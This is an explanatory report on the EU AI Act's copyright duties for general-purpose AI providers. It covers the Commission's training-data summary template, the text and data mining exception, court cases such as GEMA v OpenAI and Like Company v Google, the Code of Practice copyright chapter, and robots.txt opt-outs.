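# The EU's training-data summary template and copyright obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models

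## The two duties and the copyright rule behind them

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 53 puts two copyright-related duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks, as a large language model can, and its provider is the company or body that places it on the EU market. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (the copyright policy) and publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model (the public summary). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both duties.

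The duties respond to a practical difficulty for rightsholders, the people and companies who own copyright. They can hardly object to a developer copying their work, or ask to be paid for it, if they cannot find out whether it was copied. Developers train general-purpose AI models on very large collections of text, images, music and video, which they must first copy. Much of this material is under copyright, but rightsholders seldom get to see the collections, and a finished model contains no list of what it was trained on. A rightsholder can sometimes get a model to reproduce a work by typing the right request, but a model can also be trained on a work without ever reproducing it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the public summary acknowledges that only limited information about the origin of training data is available.

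### What the Copyright Directive allows

Under a 2001 EU directive, rightsholders have the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copies of their works, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. A crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) makes a copy each time it saves a page, so its operator needs prior permission unless an exception applies. AI developers rely on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive.

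The exception covers copying only for text and data mining, which the Directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which includes opening a page that anyone can read but not getting round a paywall. The developer may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, commonly called opting out. For online content, this can mean a machine-readable notice. The best-known way to opt out is robots.txt, a file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they may visit.

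For example, if a local newspaper is free to read online, a developer may copy every article for mining without paying the publisher, unless the publisher posted a valid opt-out before the crawler arrived. In that case, the developer needs a licence.

Silence therefore counts as permission, and rightsholders must do the work of objecting. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) defends this default, arguing that it spares developers from licensing every item while still letting creators refuse. Biga acknowledges a trade-off, since easier access to data leaves its owners with less, and adds that the system needs standardised, machine-readable opt-outs to work.

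Article 3 of the Directive has a separate exception for scientific research. Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, can use it, and rightsholders cannot opt out. A company training a commercial model has to rely on Article 4 instead, although it might end up using a dataset that a non-profit body assembled under Article 3. The association LAION assembled such a dataset, according to a 2024 Hamburg court ruling described by the law firm REVERA.

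### A duty of conduct and a duty of disclosure

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the copyright policy. The provider must in particular identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Article 53(1)(d) requires the public summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025.

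The copyright policy covers how a provider gathers and uses data, while the public summary covers what it discloses afterwards. A provider can breach either duty while meeting the other. For example, one that ignored every robots.txt file but frankly described its crawling would satisfy the disclosure duty and breach the copyright policy duty. The Act does not require providers to publish their copyright policies, so the public summary is often the first place outside rightsholders can look for signs of how a provider behaved.

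Neither duty decides whether a given act of copying was lawful. That remains a matter for copyright law, and the texts involved differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Directive, Articles 3 and 4 | Member States must write the rules into national law | National courts, with the Court of Justice of the EU as final interpreter |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Binds providers directly | AI Office |
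| Template | Mandatory form for the public summary | AI Office |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter | Voluntary; commits only the providers that sign | AI Office, when it assesses a signatory's copyright policy |

The Code of Practice is a set of commitments for providers of general-purpose AI models. A signatory can follow the Code's copyright chapter to show that it has the policy Article 53(1)(c) requires. A provider that doesn't sign must still have that policy and show it some other way. Providers don't have this choice for the public summary, because the Commission treats the template as the only guidance.

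A provider that signs the Code and carries out every measure in its copyright chapter could still lose an infringement suit. The chapter states that adherence does not constitute compliance with copyright law, and that interpreting that law is for the national courts and ultimately the Court of Justice.

### Who must comply, and by when

The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act exempts providers that release models under free and open-source licences from some of its documentation duties, but not from these two. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider itself must also publish a summary, but only of the content it used for the modification.

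According to Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, any provider on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty wherever the copying for training took place. The aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

Critics object that this stretches copyright beyond its territory. Copyright is national, and courts ordinarily judge a copy by the law of the country where it was made. A developer that copies books onto servers in California may infringe American law or be protected by fair use, but on the territorial view EU copyright law does not regulate that copying. They also point out that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create an obligation by itself. Supporters reply that the Act sets a condition for selling in Europe, much as product-safety law does for toys made abroad, and gives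 rightsholders no new infringement claim over foreign copying.

A 2026 ruling by the Munich Regional Court shows how territorial copyright suits remain. The court examined the American fair use doctrine at length before finding that Suno, an American music generator, had infringed copyright in the United States through its training, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The ruling supports the critics' account of copyright law, but it does not settle whether the EU may attach conditions to its own market, and the recital looks easier to defend on that narrower question.

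The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These providers may leave gaps in the public summary if, despite their best efforts, they cannot recover some information about old training data, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must state and justify any gaps.

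The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. None of this money goes to rightsholders, who have to sue under copyright law if they want damages.

### Does the exception cover training?

The rules on opt-outs matter most if the text and data mining exception covers the training of generative models. If it does, rightsholders who want to refuse the use of their works or charge for it must opt out, and the AI Act's duties help make the opt-out effective. If it does not, developers need licences for protected works whether or not anyone has opted out, and a copyright policy that only respects opt-outs would fall well short of what the law requires.

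The EU adopted the exception in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Its wording appears to cover AI training, which is an automated analysis that extracts correlations from data. The AI Act supports this reading, since lawmakers would have had little reason to tell providers of general-purpose AI models to respect Article 4(3) opt-outs if the exception were irrelevant to them. The counter-argument is that mining produces information about works, whereas a generative model may store the works themselves and produce substitutes for them.

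#### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted much of that counter-argument. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had found that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from its repertoire, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos". Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that a simple request for a song's chorus was enough to produce the lyrics. The judges had not seen the training data, but they took the match between lyric and answer as proof that the model had memorised the text.

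The court found that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics because a user could get them back out. It made no difference that the model stores numerical probabilities instead of readable text. The exception did not excuse those copies because, in the court's view, it covers the preparatory phase, in which a developer collects material and converts it into machine-readable form, but not the later training phase, in which the works end up inside the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages.

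Under this reading, the opt-out still governs data collection, but training loses its legal protection whenever a model memorises its training data. The facts also favoured GEMA unusually strongly. It had declared a general opt-out for its repertoire, and the rightsholders had not consented to the lyrics being on the open internet, so OpenAI might well have lost even under a more generous reading of Article 4.

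The same court later ruled largely for GEMA against Suno over six songs, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. The judges found that Suno had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions and so lacked lawful access, which would rule out the exception under any interpretation. Neither judgment was final when the press reported it. In September 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells listed the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in its case entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

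#### Like Company v Google

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 4 for the whole EU, and its first case on generative AI is C-250/25, *Like Company v Google*. In July 2023 a Hungarian website reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, the answer described a purpose-built pool, gave dimensions and mentioned critics, none of which appeared in the article. The site's owner, Like Company, sued under the separate right that the 2019 Directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. The exception in Article 4 limits that right as well as copyright. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

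*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, proposed that the judges decline to answer the training questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in Szpunar's view training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. A small publisher had little means of finding out whether its articles had been used, and the public summary is supposed to make this easier.

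Szpunar addressed training anyway, for the sake of completeness, and warned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional. He agreed with the Munich judges that training involves acts of reproduction but, unlike them, concluded that the exception generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits that Szpunar sets. First, developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or break technical protections. Second, they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and possibly even a clause in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. He refers rightsholders to the AI Act's public summary to check whether developers comply.

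Szpunar was stricter about live retrieval, where a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. Retrieval can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot bypasses an effective barrier, or if the answer follows the article's expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

Much of the scholarly disagreement is about whether harm from a model's outputs should count against the copying that produced the model. Under the "three-step test", exceptions in EU copyright law may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a doctrinal analysis of the case, argues that outputs which substitute for the originals are relevant to that test. If they are, a commercially successful imitator of journalism or music is harder to fit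 under Article 4. Biga doubts that training is the most effective stage at which to intervene and prefers to protect creators at the output stage, where copyright still applies. Szpunar considered the test and found that it did not call for a narrower reading of the exception.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, instead criticises the opinion's economics. By Schrepel's count, 34 of its 239 points make claims about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. Szpunar grants, for instance, that a market in training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, which makes it harder to argue that the exception leaves normal exploitation intact. Schrepel also doubts that publishers can bargain as well as Szpunar supposes, because Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, and a publisher that blocks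 them risks disappearing from search results. This second criticism applies mainly to live retrieval. For training, Szpunar points to Google-Extended, a separate refusal signal that Google offers.

The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow such advice. Digital Policy Alert listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. The Munich court had declined to refer its own questions to the Court, although both GEMA and OpenAI had suggested it. It had noted that the Hungarian case would clarify those questions. If the judges accept Szpunar's view that the training questions are inadmissible, that clarification will have to come from another case, possibly one referred by the Munich appeal court.

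## What the public summary must disclose

The AI Act doesn't define how much detail makes a "sufficiently detailed summary". Under Recital 107, the main guidance, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Its stated purpose is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights, with due regard for providers' trade secrets. The recital's example is a list of the main data collections with a narrative explanation of the other sources.

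The AI Office had to turn this into a form that companies could fill in. Its consultation in the summer of 2024 drew over 430 responses. The office then showed a preliminary version to participants in drafting the Code of Practice and took account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the final form and the reasons for it. The Commission regards the form as a minimum, and most parts have an optional box for providers who want to disclose more.

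### What the form contains

The first part identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data as a whole. The provider ticks the types of data it used, or "modalities" (text, images, audio, video), and picks a size band for each. It also states the kinds of content, the languages covered and the latest month in which it collected data.

Providers report the size of their training data in very wide bands. The three bands for text are under 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so a company that trained on 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. Providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive.

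The second part covers where the data came from, at every stage from initial training to later fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. Live retrieval is outside the mandatory sections unless the model learns from what it fetches, so the summary will seldom help a publisher who objects to that use. The form divides sources into six kinds:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
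| Publicly available datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Private datasets from third parties | If commercially licensed from rightsholders: only whether there are any, and their modalities. Otherwise: names if publicly known, or else a general description |
| Websites crawled by the provider or on its behalf | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the collection period; the types of site; a list of the most relevant domains |
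| User data | Whether the provider trained on users' exchanges with its AI models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models | Names of the models used, if on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A narrative description, for example of books the provider scanned itself |

Providers must give the most detail about public datasets, which anyone can download, and almost none about licensed data. A provider that pays a newspaper group for its archive need only tick "yes" and "text", without naming the group. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to these contracts and so already know about them. But the group's freelance writers may not know, nor might a rival publisher trying to work out what its own archive is worth.

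If a provider trains one model on scraped novels, keeps it in-house, and trains a second on its output, the second model's summary must describe the first model's training data, if known, under the entry for synthetic data. The description must include what rightsholders need and what is necessary to stop providers from using synthetic data to avoid the other disclosures.

In the third part, the provider describes how it identified and respected opt-outs and says whether it has signed the Code of Practice. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, including unauthorised copies of protected works, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material.

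The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training on new data changes the summary's content, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. If a new version differs from the original only by extra training, its summary can cover just the extra data and link to the original summary. A rightsholder may therefore have to read several linked summaries to learn what data a recent version was trained on.

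### Which datasets and domains appear by name

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the combined size of all the public datasets the provider used in any one modality. Providers measure size after filtering and may not split a dataset to stay under the threshold.

A hypothetical provider whose public text datasets total 5 trillion tokens must name each one larger than 150 billion tokens, which is 3% of the total. It could cover a dataset of 140 billion tokens, equivalent to roughly a million full-length books, in the general description without naming it. The list of names will be short, since no more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the total.

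For websites, the provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For example, if a large provider scraped 1 million domains, it would list 100,000, while an SME with the same crawl would list 1,000, because 5% would be 50,000. The 1,000-domain cap applies whenever an SME scrapes more than 20,000 domains.

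The list gives only domain names, in the form "example.com". It need not include individual pages or the amount taken from each site. A local newspaper that ranked 100,001st in the large provider's crawl would not appear.

These figures hold only if all providers rank domains in the same way, which the form does not ensure. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule soon after it appeared. The preliminary version was clearer because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, it would have had larger providers list the top 10% of domains for each modality. The final text instead requires a list drawn up "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which a provider could read as permission to rank domains from all modalities together.

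Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, criticises the combined ranking of text, image and video sources in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). If most of a model's training data is text, the ranking may leave out the sites that supplied its images and video, even where those sites were essential to what the model can do. The form also doesn't specify a unit for comparing a video with an article. Open Future mentions file size, tokens, processing time and effect on the model's performance as candidates, and fears that companies will choose whichever lets them disclose least. Ranking by file size could also push text publishers such as newspapers off the list, because a few minutes of video take up more storage than hundreds of news articles.

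A bigger gap comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use instead of, or alongside, their own crawlers. The form treats a snapshot of the archive as a publicly available dataset, so a provider that used one must name it if it is large enough, but does not have to list any of the domains in it. A publisher can look up its site in the archive, but developers filter such archives heavily before training. A provider that used only part of a large dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part, but this won't tell a publisher whether its pages were kept.

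### The argument over individual works

On 30 July 2025, six days after the template came out, forty organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it. In the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, they said the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the protected works used in training. They called the whole package of implementing measures, including the Code of Practice, a betrayal of the Act's objectives and urged the Commission to revisit it.

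The summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights. Recital 107 states this purpose explicitly, and the Commission repeats it. However, the recital also refers to the protection of trade secrets, and it uses the word "facilitate", which is weaker than "enable".

There is good evidence for the next premise, that rightsholders cannot enforce their rights without knowing whether a provider used their work. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, the CSPLA, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) report that when a rightsholder asks about suspected unauthorised use, the provider asks which work was used and from which source, which the rightsholder cannot find out. Like Company had no such proof against Google, which is partly why Szpunar would leave the training questions unanswered.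 GEMA relied on the chatbot's answers, but only owners of works that a model reproduces in its output can do the same.

Readers cannot tell from the public summary whether a provider used a particular work, as the Commission concedes. If the summary lists a domain, the provider used something from that site, but readers cannot tell which pages, and the provider may also have used sites that are not listed. Songwriters and photographers are worse off than newspapers because their work often sits on sites they do not run. A photographer learns very little from seeing a large photo-sharing platform on the list.

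The premises are sound, and it follows that the summary alone will rarely support a lawsuit. It is harder to establish whether the Act required more. The Commission replies that Article 53 calls for a "summary", and that details of specific works would go beyond it. Recital 107 supports that reading, since it gives listing the main data collections as an example. Some stakeholders also rely on Recital 108, under which the AI Office does not carry out work-by-work assessments. Bensamoun and colleagues answer that Recital 108 limits what the Office has to check, not what providers have to list. They are right about the wording, but it only allows for a list of works without requiring one.

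For sites missing from the list, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily and in good faith tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a specific domain. The Commission also points to mediation and to Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets courts order the disclosure of information. Article 8 applies within infringement proceedings, so a rightsholder already needs enough evidence to bring a claim.

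### Trade secrets and burden

Developers object to fuller disclosure mainly because it would help their competitors. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) quotes a position paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. The association wanted trade secrets "safeguarded at all costs" and called the exact content of training data very sensitive.

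EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future argues that much of the information at issue fails this test because public websites and downloadable datasets are not secret, and a summary of a private dataset does not allow anyone to rebuild it. The argument is weaker for lists of websites, because the legal definition also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that may be public individually. A developer may have spent a good deal of money learning which 100,000 public websites are worth training on.

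Bensamoun and colleagues have a better answer to this. They think a provider should list everything it harvested, before any filtering, but may keep secret which material it retained and how it processed it. That list would still show rightsholders where to look. They also note, as Open Future does, that the EU's trade secrets directive allows EU law to require disclosure in the public interest. Trade secrecy therefore does not prevent lawmakers from demanding a longer list, although they told the Commission in Recital 107 to take trade secrets into account.

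The other objection is the work involved. Bensamoun and colleagues accept that providers would struggle to answer constant requests from millions of individuals, but they argue that companies that build models with billions of parameters should be able to list billions of web addresses. The comparison is loose, because training produces parameters automatically. However, crawlers commonly record the address and time of each page they fetch, so much of the data for such a list should exist.

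### Proposals for a more useful summary

Several groups proposed stricter forms before the Commission adopted its template. Open Future, which developed a blueprint with the Mozilla Foundation, sees parts of it in the final version, including the coverage of every training stage and the division of data sources, but says the Commission watered down the rest. The blueprint called for precise dataset sizes, more information about licensed data, and technical details of filtering and anonymisation, while the official form accepts general descriptions. Open Future expects companies to respond with stock phrases about state-of-the-art filtering. The comparison on domains is mixed. The blueprint asked for the top 5% or 100,000, lower than the 10% that larger providers now face, but it applied that threshold to each modality separately and called for a weighted list.

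The French report, which Bensamoun and colleagues presented in December 2024, would have gone further. Its form requires only a general description of open content, such as public-domain books and freely licensed text. For other material taken from the web, providers would list every web address with the date of collection and explain how they had complied with EU law. Datasets from third parties would need identifiers such as ISBNs where available. If a provider could not separate open from protected material in a dataset, the stricter rules would apply to all of it. Like the Commission, the report would require providers to disclose only that licensing agreements exist.

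A newspaper could search such a list for its own articles. An author whose novel had reached the training data through a pirate site would still have trouble, because they would need to know the site's address. The list would also show content before filtering, so some works on it might never have reached the model. Bensamoun and colleagues would handle this through complaints to the AI Office or a national authority, where the provider could prove in confidence that it had not used the work.

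In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether published descriptions are the right tool for copyright. They describe three ways disclosure rules can fail: the required information may not match the rule's goal, nobody may check it, or publishing it may change nothing. To address the first, they match each goal with the least disclosure that would achieve it. For copyright protection, that is "membership access", which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. They found no current policy that mandates it. The closest EU equivalent is the Commission's request procedure, but it is voluntary for providers and works by web domain rather than by document.

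Membership access is costly and may expose proprietary methods, and nobody can verify the answers without access to the training data. It is also not always clear what counts as a match, since a dataset may hold a translation, a paraphrase or scattered quotations. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that a model can complete a passage word for word that was not in its training data. They use American food labels to show that a disclosure may be worth little if nobody checks it. When regulators sampled products in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content.

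The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, sides largely with rightsholders. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. In the preamble, Parliament states that transparency must consist of an itemised list of each piece of protected content used for training or live retrieval, and that merely identifying third-party content does not reveal a trade secret. Parliament is more cautious in the operative paragraphs, where it calls on the Commission to improve the form and to propose that providers report their use of protected works to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, with due regard for trade secrets.

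An itemised list of copyrighted works would be difficult to compile. Copyright arises without registration, as Parliament notes, so providers have no complete register against which to check billions of pages. Reporting the list to an intermediary would at least avoid disclosing it to competitors.

Parliament's other main proposal might do more for rightsholders. If a provider had not fully met the transparency obligations, courts would presume that it had used the protected works in question unless it proved otherwise. The provider is far better placed to supply that proof because it holds the records. If full compliance required the itemised list, almost every provider would fall short and face the presumption, but if it required only the existing form, the presumption would apply just to those that filled it in badly.

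In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission defended the template and again recommended the voluntary request procedure. It did not commit to an itemised list or a presumption of use, but said it would review the template where necessary and explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

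The Commission had already opened a wider copyright review by then. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission is examining whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, and may propose targeted legislation in early 2027. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), the licensing organisation's outline for an October consultation on copyright, asks for less than Parliament does. It calls for best practices and mechanisms to implement the existing template.

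## The Code's copyright chapter and how opt-outs work

The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice is the fullest guide to the other duty, which is to have a copyright policy. Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with AI companies, rightsholders and others, and it went through three drafts. The final version was due by 2 May 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

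### The five measures

The chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, consists mostly of firm commitments. A few provisions only encourage signatories to act.

| Measure | Firm commitment | Encouragement only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Write the copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, carry it out and make named staff or teams responsible for it | Publish a summary of the policy |
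| 1.2 Lawful access | When crawling, do not get round paywalls or other technical protections, and leave out sites that EU or EEA courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers | None |
| 1.3 Opt-outs | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt, respect certain other machine-readable protocols, and publish information about the crawlers | Help develop new standards; if the signatory runs a search engine, make sure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's indexing |
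| 1.4 Outputs | Build in proportionate safeguards against infringing reproductions of training content, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use | None |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders | None |

The rule on infringing sites covers a pirate library only once a court or public authority has recognised that the site infringes copyright persistently, repeatedly and on a commercial scale. A new pirate site may therefore fall outside the rule for years, although copying from it could still be unlawful.

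The safeguards on outputs address cases like GEMA's, in which ChatGPT recited song lyrics on request. They apply whether the signatory builds the model into its own chatbot or supplies it to another company. Signatories must ban infringing uses in their terms of use, but providers of open-source models, who cannot control what users do with a downloaded copy, need only warn in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.

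Rightsholders can complain only that a signatory has broken its commitments under the chapter. The signatory must handle complaints diligently and within a "reasonable time", but the chapter sets no deadline and provides no appeal to an outside body.

### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with a note that some signatures might take time to appear. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

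xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

The criticism that the copyright chapter goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 53(1)(c) mentions opt-outs but not pirate sites, infringing outputs or complaints. However, the article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law as a whole and introduces opt-outs with the words "in particular", so they are one part of the duty. Lawful access is a condition of the text and data mining exception, so a good policy should cover it. The complaints procedure has a weaker basis in the Act, but a provider that objects to it can stay out of the Code, as xAI and Meta did.

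### How robots.txt works

A website owner who wants to keep one AI crawler out can put these two lines in a file called robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, in this case the one OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second line is an instruction not to visit any page, because the slash stands for the whole site. Replacing the slash with "/photos/" would limit the instruction to that folder.

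The file does not block access, so it works only if crawlers read it and comply. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) made this point about opt-out tools generally in a 2025 study, according to CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*. The tools express a rightsholder's wishes, and developers have to configure their crawlers to respect them. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to following what was a voluntary convention.

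These two lines also leave every other crawler free to access the site. The owner has to add an entry for each one, including new ones as companies launch them. An asterisk in place of the name covers all crawlers, but this includes those of search engines, and few publishers can do without appearing in search results. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the EUIPO regards robots.txt as only a temporary solution, mainly because it cannot distinguish finely enough between uses.

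On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a partial remedy and promised to support it by 2027. A few added lines in robots.txt would refuse AI training by all crawlers at once (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The proposal is a draft with no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF receives over 1,000 each year. The Code commits signatories to the current standard and to later versions that the IETF shows to be workable, so it does not clearly oblige them to follow the new signal yet, though the support of the largest companies may matter more in practice.

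The signal covers only training. Cooper finds it notable that the proposal has no equivalent for search, since Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the entire search market, could have made it simple for sites to accept search and refuse training. The Code encourages signatories with search engines to protect the indexing of sites that opt out, but does not require it.

### Where robots.txt fails

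Suppose a photographer licenses a picture to a magazine, which publishes it online. Only the magazine can edit its robots.txt file. If the magazine allows AI crawlers, the photographer cannot use that file to object, and blocking crawlers on the photographer's own site has no effect on the magazine's.

A reader then copies the picture to a blog. A signatory's crawler checks the blog's robots.txt, finds no block and takes the picture, even if both the magazine and the photographer have opted out. The copy on the blog may infringe copyright, but an ordinary blog will not appear on any official list of persistent commercial infringers.

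If the signatory's crawler copies the picture in May and the magazine adds a block in June, the crawler must obey the block on its next visit, but the chapter does not commit the signatory to deleting the earlier copy or retraining a model. Copyright law determines whether the signatory may mine the stored copy again after the opt-out.

The largest gap is datasets that someone else scraped. Measure 1.3 applies to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A signatory that downloads a ready-made dataset has used no crawler, so it has made no commitment to check whether the dataset's maker respected opt-outs. The chapter says only that copyright law still applies to such material.

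The third draft went further. It would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the third party's crawlers had followed robots.txt, but the experts removed this measure from the final text. Rightsholders who complain that the drafts grew weaker are right on this point, and the change matters a good deal because so many developers rely on Common Crawl. Developers can fairly reply that they cannot reconstruct what millions of robots.txt files contained when another organisation's crawler visited. But asking that organisation how it configured its crawler is much easier, and the draft would have required little more.

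### Opt-outs in ordinary language

A website can also prohibit scraping in its terms of use. In the Hamburg case of *Kneschke v LAION*, the courts considered whether such a prohibition is "machine-readable". The association LAION was building a dataset of nearly six billion links to images, with captions. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from accessing the site.

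In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under the exception for scientific research, which allows no opt-outs. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the agency's clause was valid, but the judges leaned towards accepting ordinary language as machine-readable if software available at the time of the copying could interpret it. They pointed to the AI Act's mention of state-of-the-art technologies.

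The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a stricter view of the clause. It held that a machine must be able to act on an opt-out automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that 2021 technology could do this with the agency's terms. The opt-out therefore failed, and LAION could rely on the general text and data mining exception as well as the one for research.

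Both courts tied the answer to the technology of the day, and they differed less on that principle than on how to apply it. Language models can now read terms of use easily, so the same clause might succeed against a crawler in 2026, a possibility Szpunar's opinion left open. But a crawler would have to find and correctly interpret the terms on each of millions of sites, which is harder than reading a single page.

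Signatories of the Code commit to follow robots.txt and other recognised protocols, which do not include a sentence in the terms of use. But the chapter expressly preserves the right to opt out in any appropriate manner, so a signatory could keep every commitment in Measure 1.3 and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid opt-out clause in those terms.

Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a post by Paul Keller of Open Future, argues that courts alone cannot make opt-outs work. Machines can act on opt-outs only if everyone uses the same terms for the uses they refuse, but competing vocabularies have multiplied. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare offers three categories, for training, AI input and search, while a licensing scheme backed mainly by American publishers adds broader ones for all AI uses and all automated processing. If a crawler finds that one site refuses "training" and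 another refuses "text and data mining", it has to determine whether the two terms mean the same thing.

### Other machine-readable protocols

Opt-out tools are either location-based (applied to a web address) or asset-based (attached to the work itself). An asset-based opt-out could help the photographer in both the magazine and blog cases, as long as it stays in the file and the crawler's operator looks for it.

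The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, ties an opt-out to the location where a work is hosted online. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits to the file, and a group called CAWG has added a statement about data mining to that record. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, has a similar data-mining field in the metadata that photographers and agencies embed in pictures.

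Figures on the use of these tools are poor. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, gives some figures but doesn't name their source. Quinn's (2025) presentation for the IPTC compares the tools from the other side of the debate.

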